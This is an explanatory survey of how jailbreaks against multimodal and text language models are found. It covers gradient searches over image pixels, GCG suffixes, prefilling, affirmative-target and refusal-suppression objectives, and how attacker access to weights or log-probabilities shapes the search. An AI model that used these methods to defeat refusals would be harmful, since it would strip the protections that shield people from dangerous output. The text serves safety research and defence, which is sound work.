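# Likelihood-based and gradient-free jailbreak search against multimodal language models, compared with token-level attacks

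## Background: how multimodal models read images and why they refuse

A multimodal language model takes images or sound as input as well as text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, takes an image and a text prompt and writes a text reply. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. People write many jailbreaks by hand. Algorithms find others by starting with an arbitrary image, sound clip or string of text and changing it repeatedly until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Some of these algorithms need the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), while others need only its output probabilities or only its replies.

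### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a row of numbers called the token's embedding. From the sequence of vectors, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, Vo (2026) therefore writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

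When the input includes an image, every factor depends on the image too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the vision-language model LLaVA, use this product to train the model. In simplified notation, the probability of a reply y of L tokens, given an image v and an instruction x, is

$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

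Suppose a model is given a photograph of a cat and assigns the three tokens of "The cat sleeps" the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so the whole reply has probability 0.04. With a photograph of a dog, the probability of "cat" might fall to 0.01, which lowers the reply's probability to 0.002. The instruction and the weights are the same in both cases, so the change of picture alone makes the sentence twenty times less likely. A search over pictures can likewise raise the probability of a chosen sentence.

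### How models learn to refuse

A model trained only to predict internet text follows instructions poorly, probably because the internet contains few pairs of instructions and answers, and it reproduces the bias and profanity of its data (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and training shifts the model towards those they prefer. If the examples and preferences favour refusing harmful requests, the model learns to refuse them.

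Refusal training makes the tokens of "I'm sorry, but" very likely after a harmful request and those of a compliant opening very unlikely. The compliant opening still has some probability, though, and a different input can raise it.

Even ordinary rewording can change whether a model refuses. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that conventional refusal training teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent it infers from the prompt. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same pyrotechnic details. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison,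 this improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

The problem is still unsolved for text-only models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. They looked for refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability and allows correction through small edits. No method met all three criteria, and they warn against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

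### An image in an adapter-based model

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, so a 224 by 224 image is a list of 150,528 numbers. An adapter-based model takes an existing language model and adds parts that turn this list into vectors the language model can use.

The first part is the vision encoder. It usually cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and then lets the vectors exchange information, so that each ends up holding both local detail and something of the whole scene. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the small picture above gives 256 vectors. The second part, the connector (or adapter), converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the same length as the language model's token embeddings. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix W:

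$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where X_v is the image, g the encoder and H_v the sequence that enters the language model alongside the embeddings of the prompt. The encoder in LLaVA is CLIP, a network that had earlier learned to match pictures with captions, and the language model is Vicuna, an open chat model of 2023. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images.

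Other connectors process the encoder's output more heavily. MiniGPT-4 (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), built to imitate GPT-4's image abilities, passes that output through a Q-Former, a small network with a fixed set of learned queries. Each query gathers information from the whole image and yields one vector. Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained only a linear layer connecting the Q-Former to Vicuna and froze everything else, which took about ten hours on four GPUs. InstructBLIP (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former. The same image therefore reaches its language model as different vectors when the question changes, which matters to an attacker who wants one image to work across many requests.

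MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP inherit their refusals from Vicuna, the language model they are built on. Their builders left Vicuna unchanged, and Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that without an image both models are identical to it. Vicuna picked up refusals similar to ChatGPT's by training on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT. The refusals were therefore learned from text, and images enter through a channel that played no part in that training. The image channel also gives the language model a wider range of inputs. A text prompt can supply only the vectors in the embedding table, one per token, while the connector can supply vectors that lie between the table's rows or far from all of them.

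According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), most multimodal models still use a pretrained vision encoder, but among newer designs, Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch together with the rest of the model, and some models drop the encoder and project patches of pixels directly into the language model. In all these designs, a slight change in the pixels still produces a slight change in the vectors.

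### An image in an early-fusion model

An early-fusion model gives up that property. It turns an image into discrete tokens, like the tokens of text, and one network processes both kinds in a single sequence. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) puts the contrast in formulas. In late fusion, which covers the adapter-based models, each input m_i passes through its own encoder E_i and projection P_i before it reaches the language model:

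$$F_{\text{late}} = G\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\{P_i(E_i(m_i))\})\big), \qquad F_{\text{early}} = \mathrm{Transformer}\Big(\bigcup_i T(m_i)\Big).$$

G is an output stage added at the end. In early fusion, a tokenizer T converts every input into tokens, and a single transformer, the standard network design behind language models, processes them all.

Attack research has used Meta's Chameleon, released in 2024, as its example. Chameleon's image tokenizer first computes 1,024 vectors from the picture (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*). It then quantises them by replacing each vector with the closest entry in a fixed codebook and keeping only that entry's number. After this step, the image is a string of 1,024 symbols. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on the same design, gives the codebook 8,192 entries within a shared vocabulary of 65,536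 tokens.

Some recent models still use discrete image tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Swiss open model of the same name, which adds 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to its original vocabulary of 131,072 entries. One reason for using discrete codes was that the model can learn to predict them from images without captions. The report also implies that calling a model "unified" doesn't establish that it uses discrete tokens. The encoder-free Gemma 4 12B also handles text, images and audio in one network, but it takes in pixels and sound as continuous values. The difference that matters to an attacker is whether the pixels are quantised before they reach the network.

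### What a gradient gives a search

An attack can search for an image that lowers a loss, a number that falls as the target output becomes more probable. The gradient of the loss gives the slope for each number in the input, meaning how steeply the loss rises or falls when that number changes a little. Suppose an image has two pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with slopes of −3 and +0.5. Raising the first value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.03, and lowering the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.005. Backpropagation, a calculation that runs backwards through the network's layers, computes the slopes for all 150,528 values of a small image in one pass, but it needs the model's weights. Without them, testing each value separately would take at least one trial per value.

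A gradient is reliable only for small steps, which pixels allow. A pixel value is one of 256 whole numbers, which is why Carlini and colleagues call pixels "(near) continuous", but a step of 1/255 of the range is small enough that a search can treat the value as a real number and round at the end.

Text has no such steps, because token numbers are just labels, and token 4,001 is no closer in meaning to token 4,002 than to any other. A search can compute the gradient at a token's embedding to find which way to move the vector, but the improved vector will almost never be the embedding of an actual token. The search has to swap one whole token for another, and the gradient at the old token is only a rough guide to the loss at the new one. Token-level attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023) use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then test them.

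Images also offer far more possible inputs than text. Qi and colleagues compare a 224 by 224 pixel image, which takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, with a text of 32 tokens from a dictionary of 10,000 words. The image has about 10^362,507 possible values and the text at most 10^128. The larger space helps an attacker because the gradient covers all the pixel values at once. It would not help a blind search, which would only have more possibilities to try.

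Quantisation removes this advantage. With a codebook containing the entries 0, 1 and 2, for example, encoder outputs of 1.3 and 1.4 both become 1, and the result jumps to 2 just past 1.5. The slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so backpropagation gives no useful information about the pixels. Searching for an image against Chameleon is therefore a discrete problem again, unless the attacker replaces the quantiser with a smooth approximation, as Rando and colleagues did.

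### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Searches of this kind began with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), it is an input x̃ that is a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a natural input x but for which the network gives the wrong output.

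The best-known case is a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and, after an invisible change, labelled a gibbon with high confidence; *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reprints it. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method. The method adds to the picture

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

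where J is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, θ its weights, and ε the size of the step. Every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount, up or down, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely. The paper attributes the effect to networks behaving almost linearly, so that many tiny contributions add up. Invented numbers show the scale. If each of 150,528 values has a slope of size 0.001 and moves by 1/255 in the right direction, the loss changes by about 0.59. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.0015.

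A jailbreak image can come from the same mathematics as an adversarial attack, but it has a different goal. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which seek an incorrect output, from jailbreaks, which seek an unauthorised one. A harmful reply may still be accurate. Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak. An attacker targeting a classifier can check directly whether the top label is "gibbon", but thousands of differently worded replies from a language model would count as harmful help. Carlini and colleagues add that a judge can assess a reply only after the model has generated it token by token, and differentiating through that process takes a lot of computation. They instead aim for a fixed opening and let the model continue from there.

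The change to the image also often doesn't have to be invisible. A user who attacks a model directly has nobody to hide the image from, and Rando and colleagues put no limit on how distorted their images may look. Stealth matters more when a third party plants an image for someone else's assistant to read.

### The models that recur

Four small open models appear repeatedly in this research. For the three adapter-based models, the last column of the table gives the share of replies with at least one toxic attribute when Qi and colleagues ran 1,225 provocative prompts with no attack. For Chameleon, it gives the refusals that Rando and colleagues counted on 80 harmful requests.

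| Model | Year | Language model inside | Route of the image | Behaviour without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 2023 | Vicuna, frozen | encoder, Q-Former, linear layer | 34.8% toxic |
| InstructBLIP | 2023 | Vicuna or FlanT5, frozen | encoder, Q-Former that also takes the instruction, linear layer | 34.2% toxic |
| LLaVA | 2023 | Vicuna at first; LLaMA-2-Chat in the version Qi and colleagues tested | encoder, linear layer | 9.2% toxic (LLaMA-2-Chat version) |
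| Chameleon-7B | 2024 | none separate | 1,024 discrete tokens | 77.5% refused |

Different versions of LLaVA use different language models, including Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat. LLaMA-2-Chat was trained with instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF, and Qi and colleagues considered it the most thoroughly aligned open model of its time. A result on the LLaMA-2-Chat version is therefore weak evidence about the Vicuna version.

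Some models also had weak safeguards before any attack. Given an ordinary picture and 40 hand-written harmful instructions, MiniGPT-4 complied in 20 to 50 per cent of samples, depending on the category. If an attack on such a model reaches 80 per cent, some of that compliance would have happened without it. By contrast, judges rated only 2.5 per cent of Chameleon-7B's unattacked replies unsafe.

All four models are far weaker than the multimodal models of 2026. In the MiniGPT-4 team's own test, their model could explain why a meme was funny for only 8 of 25 memes. Carlini and colleagues attacked a model and got it to answer a request for help with a murder, but found the advice rather poor. They attributed this to the model's incompetence and noted that a better model might give more usable help.

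## The likelihood of an affirmative reply as the quantity to maximise

Most of these searches pursue the same intermediate goal, a high probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing. For each harmful request q_i, the attacker writes a target reply a_i, usually a single sentence that says yes and names the thing requested. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, define the search for a jailbreak image as

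$$\max_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(a_i \mid q_i, x), \qquad x \in [0, 255]^d,$$

where x is the image, d the number of its pixel values and M the number of requests. With M = 1 the search looks for an image that works on one request, and with a larger M it looks for a universal one. In a token-level attack x is a string of text, but the sum is the same. With a minus sign in front, it is the loss that many papers minimise. Because the target is only an opening, the attacker does not need to know the harmful answer.

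### A worked example

Suppose a target has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9. The log-likelihood is

$$\ln 0.02 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.9 \approx -3.912 - 0.105 - 0.051 - 0.105 \approx -4.17,$$

and the model would write the whole target about 1.5 per cent of the time. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the first token. If a new input raises that token to 0.6 and leaves the others alone, the log-likelihood becomes about −0.77 and the target's probability 46 per cent. Making the other three tokens certain would have improved the score only to −3.91.

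The logarithm also affects how a universal search divides its effort among targets. Raising one target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the sum of log-probabilities, as does raising another's from 0.1 to 1, although only the second change makes an affirmative reply likely.

When the target is long, a low total loss can hide an unlikely first token. Suppose the target has 20 tokens. One input gives the first token a probability of 0.02 and the other nineteen 0.99 each, for a loss of 4.10. Another gives every token 0.8, for a loss of 4.46. The search selects the first input, even though the model would almost never begin the target in response to it. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern when they used GCG to attack Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some suffixes with a low total loss failed because the first token was still unlikely, so the model began with a refusal and kept refusing.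 They then tried every suffix the search had considered, not only the one with the lowest loss. Success on 30 requests rose from 20 to 77 per cent, though part of that gain must come from the many extra attempts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, address the problem by giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss.

### Why the opening matters

A likely agreement helps an attacker only if harmful content follows it. The probability of a harmful reply satisfies

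$$P(\text{harm} \mid q, x) \;\ge\; p(a \mid q, x)\cdot P(\text{harm} \mid a, q, x),$$

and the objective contains only the first factor. If the target has a probability of 0.6 but only one in ten replies that begin with it gives real help, those replies contribute just 6 per cent.

The main reason to expect a high second factor is that safety training can be shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions. They gave both versions harmful requests followed by harmful answers and measured how far their predictions diverged at each token of the answer. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means safety training had mainly changed how the models start a reply.

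Starting a reply with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of 330 test requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also started the safety-trained version's replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling. The model went on to give harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases after five such tokens and 57.0 per cent after forty. An optimised image or suffix exploits the same weakness by making the model generate a compliant opening itself.

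They attribute this to a gap in the training data. People don't naturally write example replies that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful openings, so it can't learn to recover from them. To test this idea, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples that switch from a harmful answer to a refusal. Prefilling then succeeded no more than 4.5 per cent of the time. GCG's success rate fell less sharply, from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on the 330 test requests.

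Later work found the weakness in newer models too. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent on several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer prefills, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25 per cent of the time. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse partway through a reply did so in only 47 to 61 per cent of cases, though the ordinary version almost never did. How deep the effect goes depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training scheme suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

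However, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 raised the success of prefilling attacks, in which the reply already begins with agreement. These suffixes must therefore do more than force the first words, which may be why GCG partly survived the deeper training. All of these experiments used text alone. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP probably share the weakness, since their refusals come from Vicuna, but that is an inference.

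### Does a likelier agreement mean more harm?

Niu and colleagues report that their success rate rose consistently with the likelihood, which they take as justifying the objective. Their definition of success is generous, though, since it includes replies that merely repeat or rephrase the request. When they tried their images on InstructBLIP, which the search had not used, they counted 33 per cent of attacks as successful, but only 6 per cent produced a direct harmful answer. In Liao and Sun's plot of a single request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes with a lower loss were also more likely to work, though many with a higher loss worked too.

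The most careful test of the premise, *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024), goes against it. They ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled every reply by hand, counting it as harmful only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and over 80 per cent of the attacks still failed. For example, one reply agreed to a request about planting a bomb and then gave gardening advice. To rule out a weak search as the cause, they also prefilled the target, which amounts to a loss of zero. This eliminated the refusals but did not raise the success rate much.

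Other researchers have also found that making an affirmative reply more likely does not always produce a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues list replies that agree and then apologise a sentence later, and others that keep repeating the target without answering. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B that gave the target a probability above 60 per cent but still drew a harmless reply. They call the objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score does not guarantee a stronger attack. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) report an extreme case, in which a GCG suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat, found in a short search, produced replies without stock refusal phrases for 76 per cent of harmful requests, against 39 per cent with no suffix. Two automated judges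 counted none of those replies as harmful.

The two sets of findings can both be right. Raising the likelihood of an affirmative reply removes refusals, which helps most when refusing is the model's main defence. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, most failed attacks on Llama-2 ended in refusal, while Gemma-2 rarely refused outright and nearly always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer instead. On a model like Gemma-2, a search can bring the likelihood close to its maximum and still gain very little.

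Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested the affirmative likelihood as a proxy by keeping a text search fixed and changing only the score it maximised. On 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the search succeeded 8 per cent of the time with the affirmative likelihood, 59 per cent with a small model's rating of how harmful the whole reply was, and 1 per cent with a random score. This comparison probably understates how well the likelihood can work. The search made small edits such as swapping synonyms, and Wu and colleagues had tuned the mix of edits to suit the harmfulness rating. Their affirmative target was also only "Sure, here is", with no mention of the request.

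### The wording of the target

The choice of target reply can matter a great deal. Rando and colleagues optimised a separate image for each of 80 requests to Chameleon and varied the target. They used two smooth approximations of the image tokenizer, one outputting embeddings and the other a weighted mix of tokens, and kept the approximation in place when they measured success.

| Target | Embedding approximation | Token-mix approximation |
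|---|---|---|
| "Sure" alone | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| "Sure" and a phrase naming the request | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| The same, while also making a refusal token less likely | 66.3% | 44.3% |

A model can easily follow "Sure" with a refusal or something irrelevant. A sentence that promises the specific thing requested leaves fewer natural ways to continue, and it also takes the reply past the first few tokens, where shallow training has most of its effect. Either effect could explain the gap, and the experiment does not separate them. Naming the request isn't enough on every model, since the targets in Zhu and colleagues' 800 attacks also named it.

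The target also has to suit the model. Llama-3 usually begins its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", and removing "Sure" from the targets lowered the loss and produced more successes. Zhu and colleagues then selected targets for each model automatically. They kept openings that were already fairly likely under the model and that, when prefilled, usually led to a complete answer, thus selecting for both factors in the inequality above. With these targets and an otherwise unchanged GCG, success on Llama-3 rose from 16 to 70 per cent. UltraBreak, an image attack designed to transfer between models, loosens the target by rewarding similar meaning instead of an exact token match.

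### Rival objectives

**A corpus of toxic text.** In their 2023 attack on MiniGPT-4, Qi, Henderson and colleagues dispensed with the affirmative target. They maximised

$$\sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x),$$

where the y_j are sentences from a small corpus of derogatory text. This is still a likelihood, but it involves neither a request nor an agreement. It relies on a general effect, that an image which makes toxic text likely will also make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests outside the corpus.

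**Refusal suppression.** Zhou and colleagues add a second term to the affirmative loss to penalise a list of common refusal phrases. They reason that refusals are few and predictable, whereas harmful answers vary widely. For a refusal token of probability p, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 0.9, about 0.1 when p is 0.1, and zero when p is zero. They use this instead of reversing the sign of the usual loss, which would be unstable because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

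The evidence for suppression is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, this method succeeded on 40 per cent of requests and GCG on 30 per cent, but the method also changes the weights of the early tokens, so suppression may not account for the whole difference. On Chameleon, the refusal term made the attack worse. Cakar and colleagues instead searched for a suffix that weakens a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. Their best version avoided refusal phrases on 91 per cent of requests, but the two judges of harm rated only 9 and 1 per cent of its replies as harmful.

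**A predicted probability of success.** Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, start from the fact that a model samples its replies, so the same input may succeed once and fail the next time. They define an input's jailbreak probability as the share of harmful replies over infinitely many samples, and estimate it from n of them:

$$\hat{p}_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(y_k), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}_X) = \frac{P_X(1-P_X)}{n}.$$

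X is the image and request together, P_X is the true probability, and C(y_k) is 1 if a judge finds the k-th reply harmful and 0 otherwise. For an input that succeeds half the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 with five replies and 0.11 with twenty.

Xu and colleagues collected such estimates for MiniGPT-4 and trained a small network for each of the model's 40 layers to predict them from that layer's hidden states, the vectors the model computes on the way to an answer. With 20 or more replies per training input, the networks for the later layers came within 0.2 of the estimate for over 80 per cent of test inputs. The attack then changes the image to push the predicted probability j towards 1 by minimising (j − 1)². This requires white-box access because the gradient has to pass back through the hidden states to the pixels. The attack needs no target sentence, but the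 attacker must first generate and judge many replies.

On MiniGPT-4 the attack succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for the toxic-corpus attack and 51.5 per cent for an ordinary image. It also changed the picture much less than the toxic-corpus attack did. The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its networks were trained on requests from the same dataset as the test, while the toxic corpus had no connection with that dataset.

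**Rewards for whole replies.** Geisler and colleagues try to maximise harm itself. If R(y) is a judge's estimate of the probability that reply y is harmful, the average of R over the model's replies is the probability of a harmful reply. A standard result from reinforcement learning, known as REINFORCE, gives the gradient of this average without differentiating through the generation of the reply:

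$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid q, x)\big].$$

In practice, the attack samples a few replies and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If two replies have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, it raises the likelihood of the first and lowers the likelihood of the second, each with a weight of 0.8. The affirmative objective is the special case in which the only sample is a fixed target with a reward of 1.

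With this objective, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful internal states, it rose from 2 to 50 per cent. The attack needs more computation because it has to generate and judge replies during the search, whereas calculating the likelihood of a fixed target takes a single pass through the model. Rewards also give little guidance at the start, when a well-trained model refuses every time and all the samples score close to zero. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a promising reply to the samples, such as the affirmative target.

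## What the attacker can see: weights, probabilities or text alone

An attacker's level of access limits both the objective they can use and the ways they can search for an input that improves it. They can raise only a score they can measure, and the likelihood of an affirmative reply depends on the model's output probabilities. Anyone with the weights can compute all of these probabilities, some APIs return a few of them, and a chat window returns none.

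### Four kinds of access

| Access to the target model | What the attacker can compute | Searches this allows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the log-likelihood of any reply, its exact gradient, and the hidden states | gradient search over pixels, GCG, attacks on internal activations |
| Probability | the probabilities of some output tokens, and changes in a loss built from them | zeroth-order estimation, random changes kept when the loss falls |
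| Text-only | a judge's verdict on each reply, and a success rate over repeated tries | rewriting after a refusal, evolutionary search on the judge's score, repeated sampling |
| Text-only, with a substitute model | everything in the first row, but for the substitute | any white-box search on the substitute, then a trial on the target |

With white-box access, the attacker runs the model on their own hardware. They can feed in any sentence as the reply, even one the model would almost never write, and read the probability of every token in a single pass. Some white-box attackers still choose a gradient-free search, for instance because backpropagation needs more memory. A gradient-free method can therefore require the weights.

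Probability access usually gives much less than this. An earlier version of Google's developer page *Content generation parameters* describes a typical arrangement, in which the interface returned the probabilities of the chosen token and up to 20 leading candidates at each position in the reply. An attacker who wants the log-likelihood of a particular target may find that some of its tokens are missing from the list. If the twentieth candidate has a probability of 0.0004 and "Sure" is not listed, the attacker knows only that "Sure" has a probability of at most 0.0004. A new image might raise it from 0.00001 to 0.0003, which improves the log-likelihood by 3.4, but the list would look the same.

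A second difficulty is that the attacker may not see the probabilities of the target's later tokens. If the model opens with "I'm" instead of "Sure", the probabilities at the second position are for tokens that follow "I'm", so the attacker learns nothing about the rest of the target. The first token's probability can still be a useful guide, since that token often accounts for most of the target's low likelihood.

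With text-only access, the attacker can estimate a probability only by counting replies. If the model writes a particular opening 1.5 per cent of the time with one image and 2 per cent of the time with another, the attacker needs about 5,500 replies to each image for the difference to reach two standard errors. An interface that returned the probabilities would show the difference with one request per image. When the model refuses nearly every time, a search is guided by small improvements, and text-only access hides almost all of them.

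Attackers who can see only the model's text tend to make larger changes to the prompt and judge the whole reply. In PAIR, a 2023 method, a second language model writes a jailbreak prompt, reads the target model's reply and rewrites the prompt. A judge's score measures the harm in the reply directly, whereas token-level attacks typically measure the likelihood of an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is".

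An attacker with text-only access can also search on a substitute, usually a downloaded open model. This gives them exact gradients for the substitute, but the resulting attack may have little effect on the real target. Such attacks generally succeed less often than white-box attacks on the target, as Chen, Wang and Wei point out in *Zer0-Jack* (2024). Attackers can also combine sources of information. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes two earlier text attacks that followed the target's probabilities and sometimes used an open model to pick promising tokens to change.

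### What papers mean by "black-box"

Many researchers call any attack that does not use the model's weights "black-box". The term covers both attackers who can see the model's probabilities and those who can see only its text replies, although their search methods have little in common.

In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) present ZO-SPSA, which estimates gradients from small changes to the image. They describe it as relying on input-output interactions without knowledge of the model. It searches for the image that makes a small collection of harmful replies most likely, which is nearly the same objective as in the toxic-corpus attack by Qi and colleagues. The attacker therefore doesn't need the weights, but does need the value of the loss, which depends on the probability of sentences chosen in advance.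 A chat window never shows that probability, and an interface that listed 20 candidate tokens at each position would rarely show it, because a safety-trained model is unlikely to write those sentences itself.

Guan and colleagues ran their search on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, three open models from 2023 whose weights make every output probability available. Their experiments are good evidence that an image search can work without backpropagation, but they do not show that it can work with only the model's text replies.

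Zer0-Jack also needs output probabilities, because it estimates gradients from the log-probability of an affirmative opening. Chen and colleagues call it the first direct black-box jailbreak method for multimodal models. In their limitations section, they write that it cannot directly attack the web versions of commercial models, and that some providers' interfaces return no probabilities. For those models, they recommend designing an attack around the generated replies instead.

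Other researchers classify the same kind of access differently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack guided by log-probabilities grey-box and reserves "black-box" for PAIR. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies probability-based attacks as white-box, because its definition includes partial visibility of a model's internals. Papers also disagree about AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Chen and colleagues use it as a black-box baseline, while Park and colleagues classify it as white-box.

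Chen and colleagues report that, on 100 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4, Zer0-Jack succeeded 95 per cent of the time and PAIR 14 per cent. Zer0-Jack could read the probability of its target after every change, while PAIR had only the model's replies, so the gap reflects this extra information as well as the quality of the search. The methods also change different inputs, as PAIR alters the text and Zer0-Jack the image.

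A paper can avoid the problem by stating what the attacker could see. The results table in Andriushchenko et al. lists this in a column with the entries "full", "logprobs" (log-probabilities) and "tokens".

### What providers expose

In that table, the attacker has full access to the Llama and Gemma models because Meta and Google published their weights. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o returned log-probabilities, and six Claude models from Anthropic returned only tokens. Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, 2025). By late 2026, both OpenAI and Google had withdrawn log-probabilities from many of their newer models.

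OpenAI now makes access to log-probabilities depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting, so they return no probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, which implies that they still return probabilities with reasoning off. A contributor to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

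Reasoning also makes the probability of an opening harder to define. The model first writes a piece of reasoning r, and the answer depends on it, so the probability of an affirmative opening a is an average over everything the model might have reasoned:

$$p(a \mid q, x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q, x)\; p(a \mid q, x, r).$$

Suppose half of the possible reasoning leads to a given opening with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.002. The average is 0.451, but a single request would reflect only one of these values. Even if an interface returned these probabilities, a search would have to average many of them to tell whether an image was better or the sampled reasoning had happened to favor the opening.

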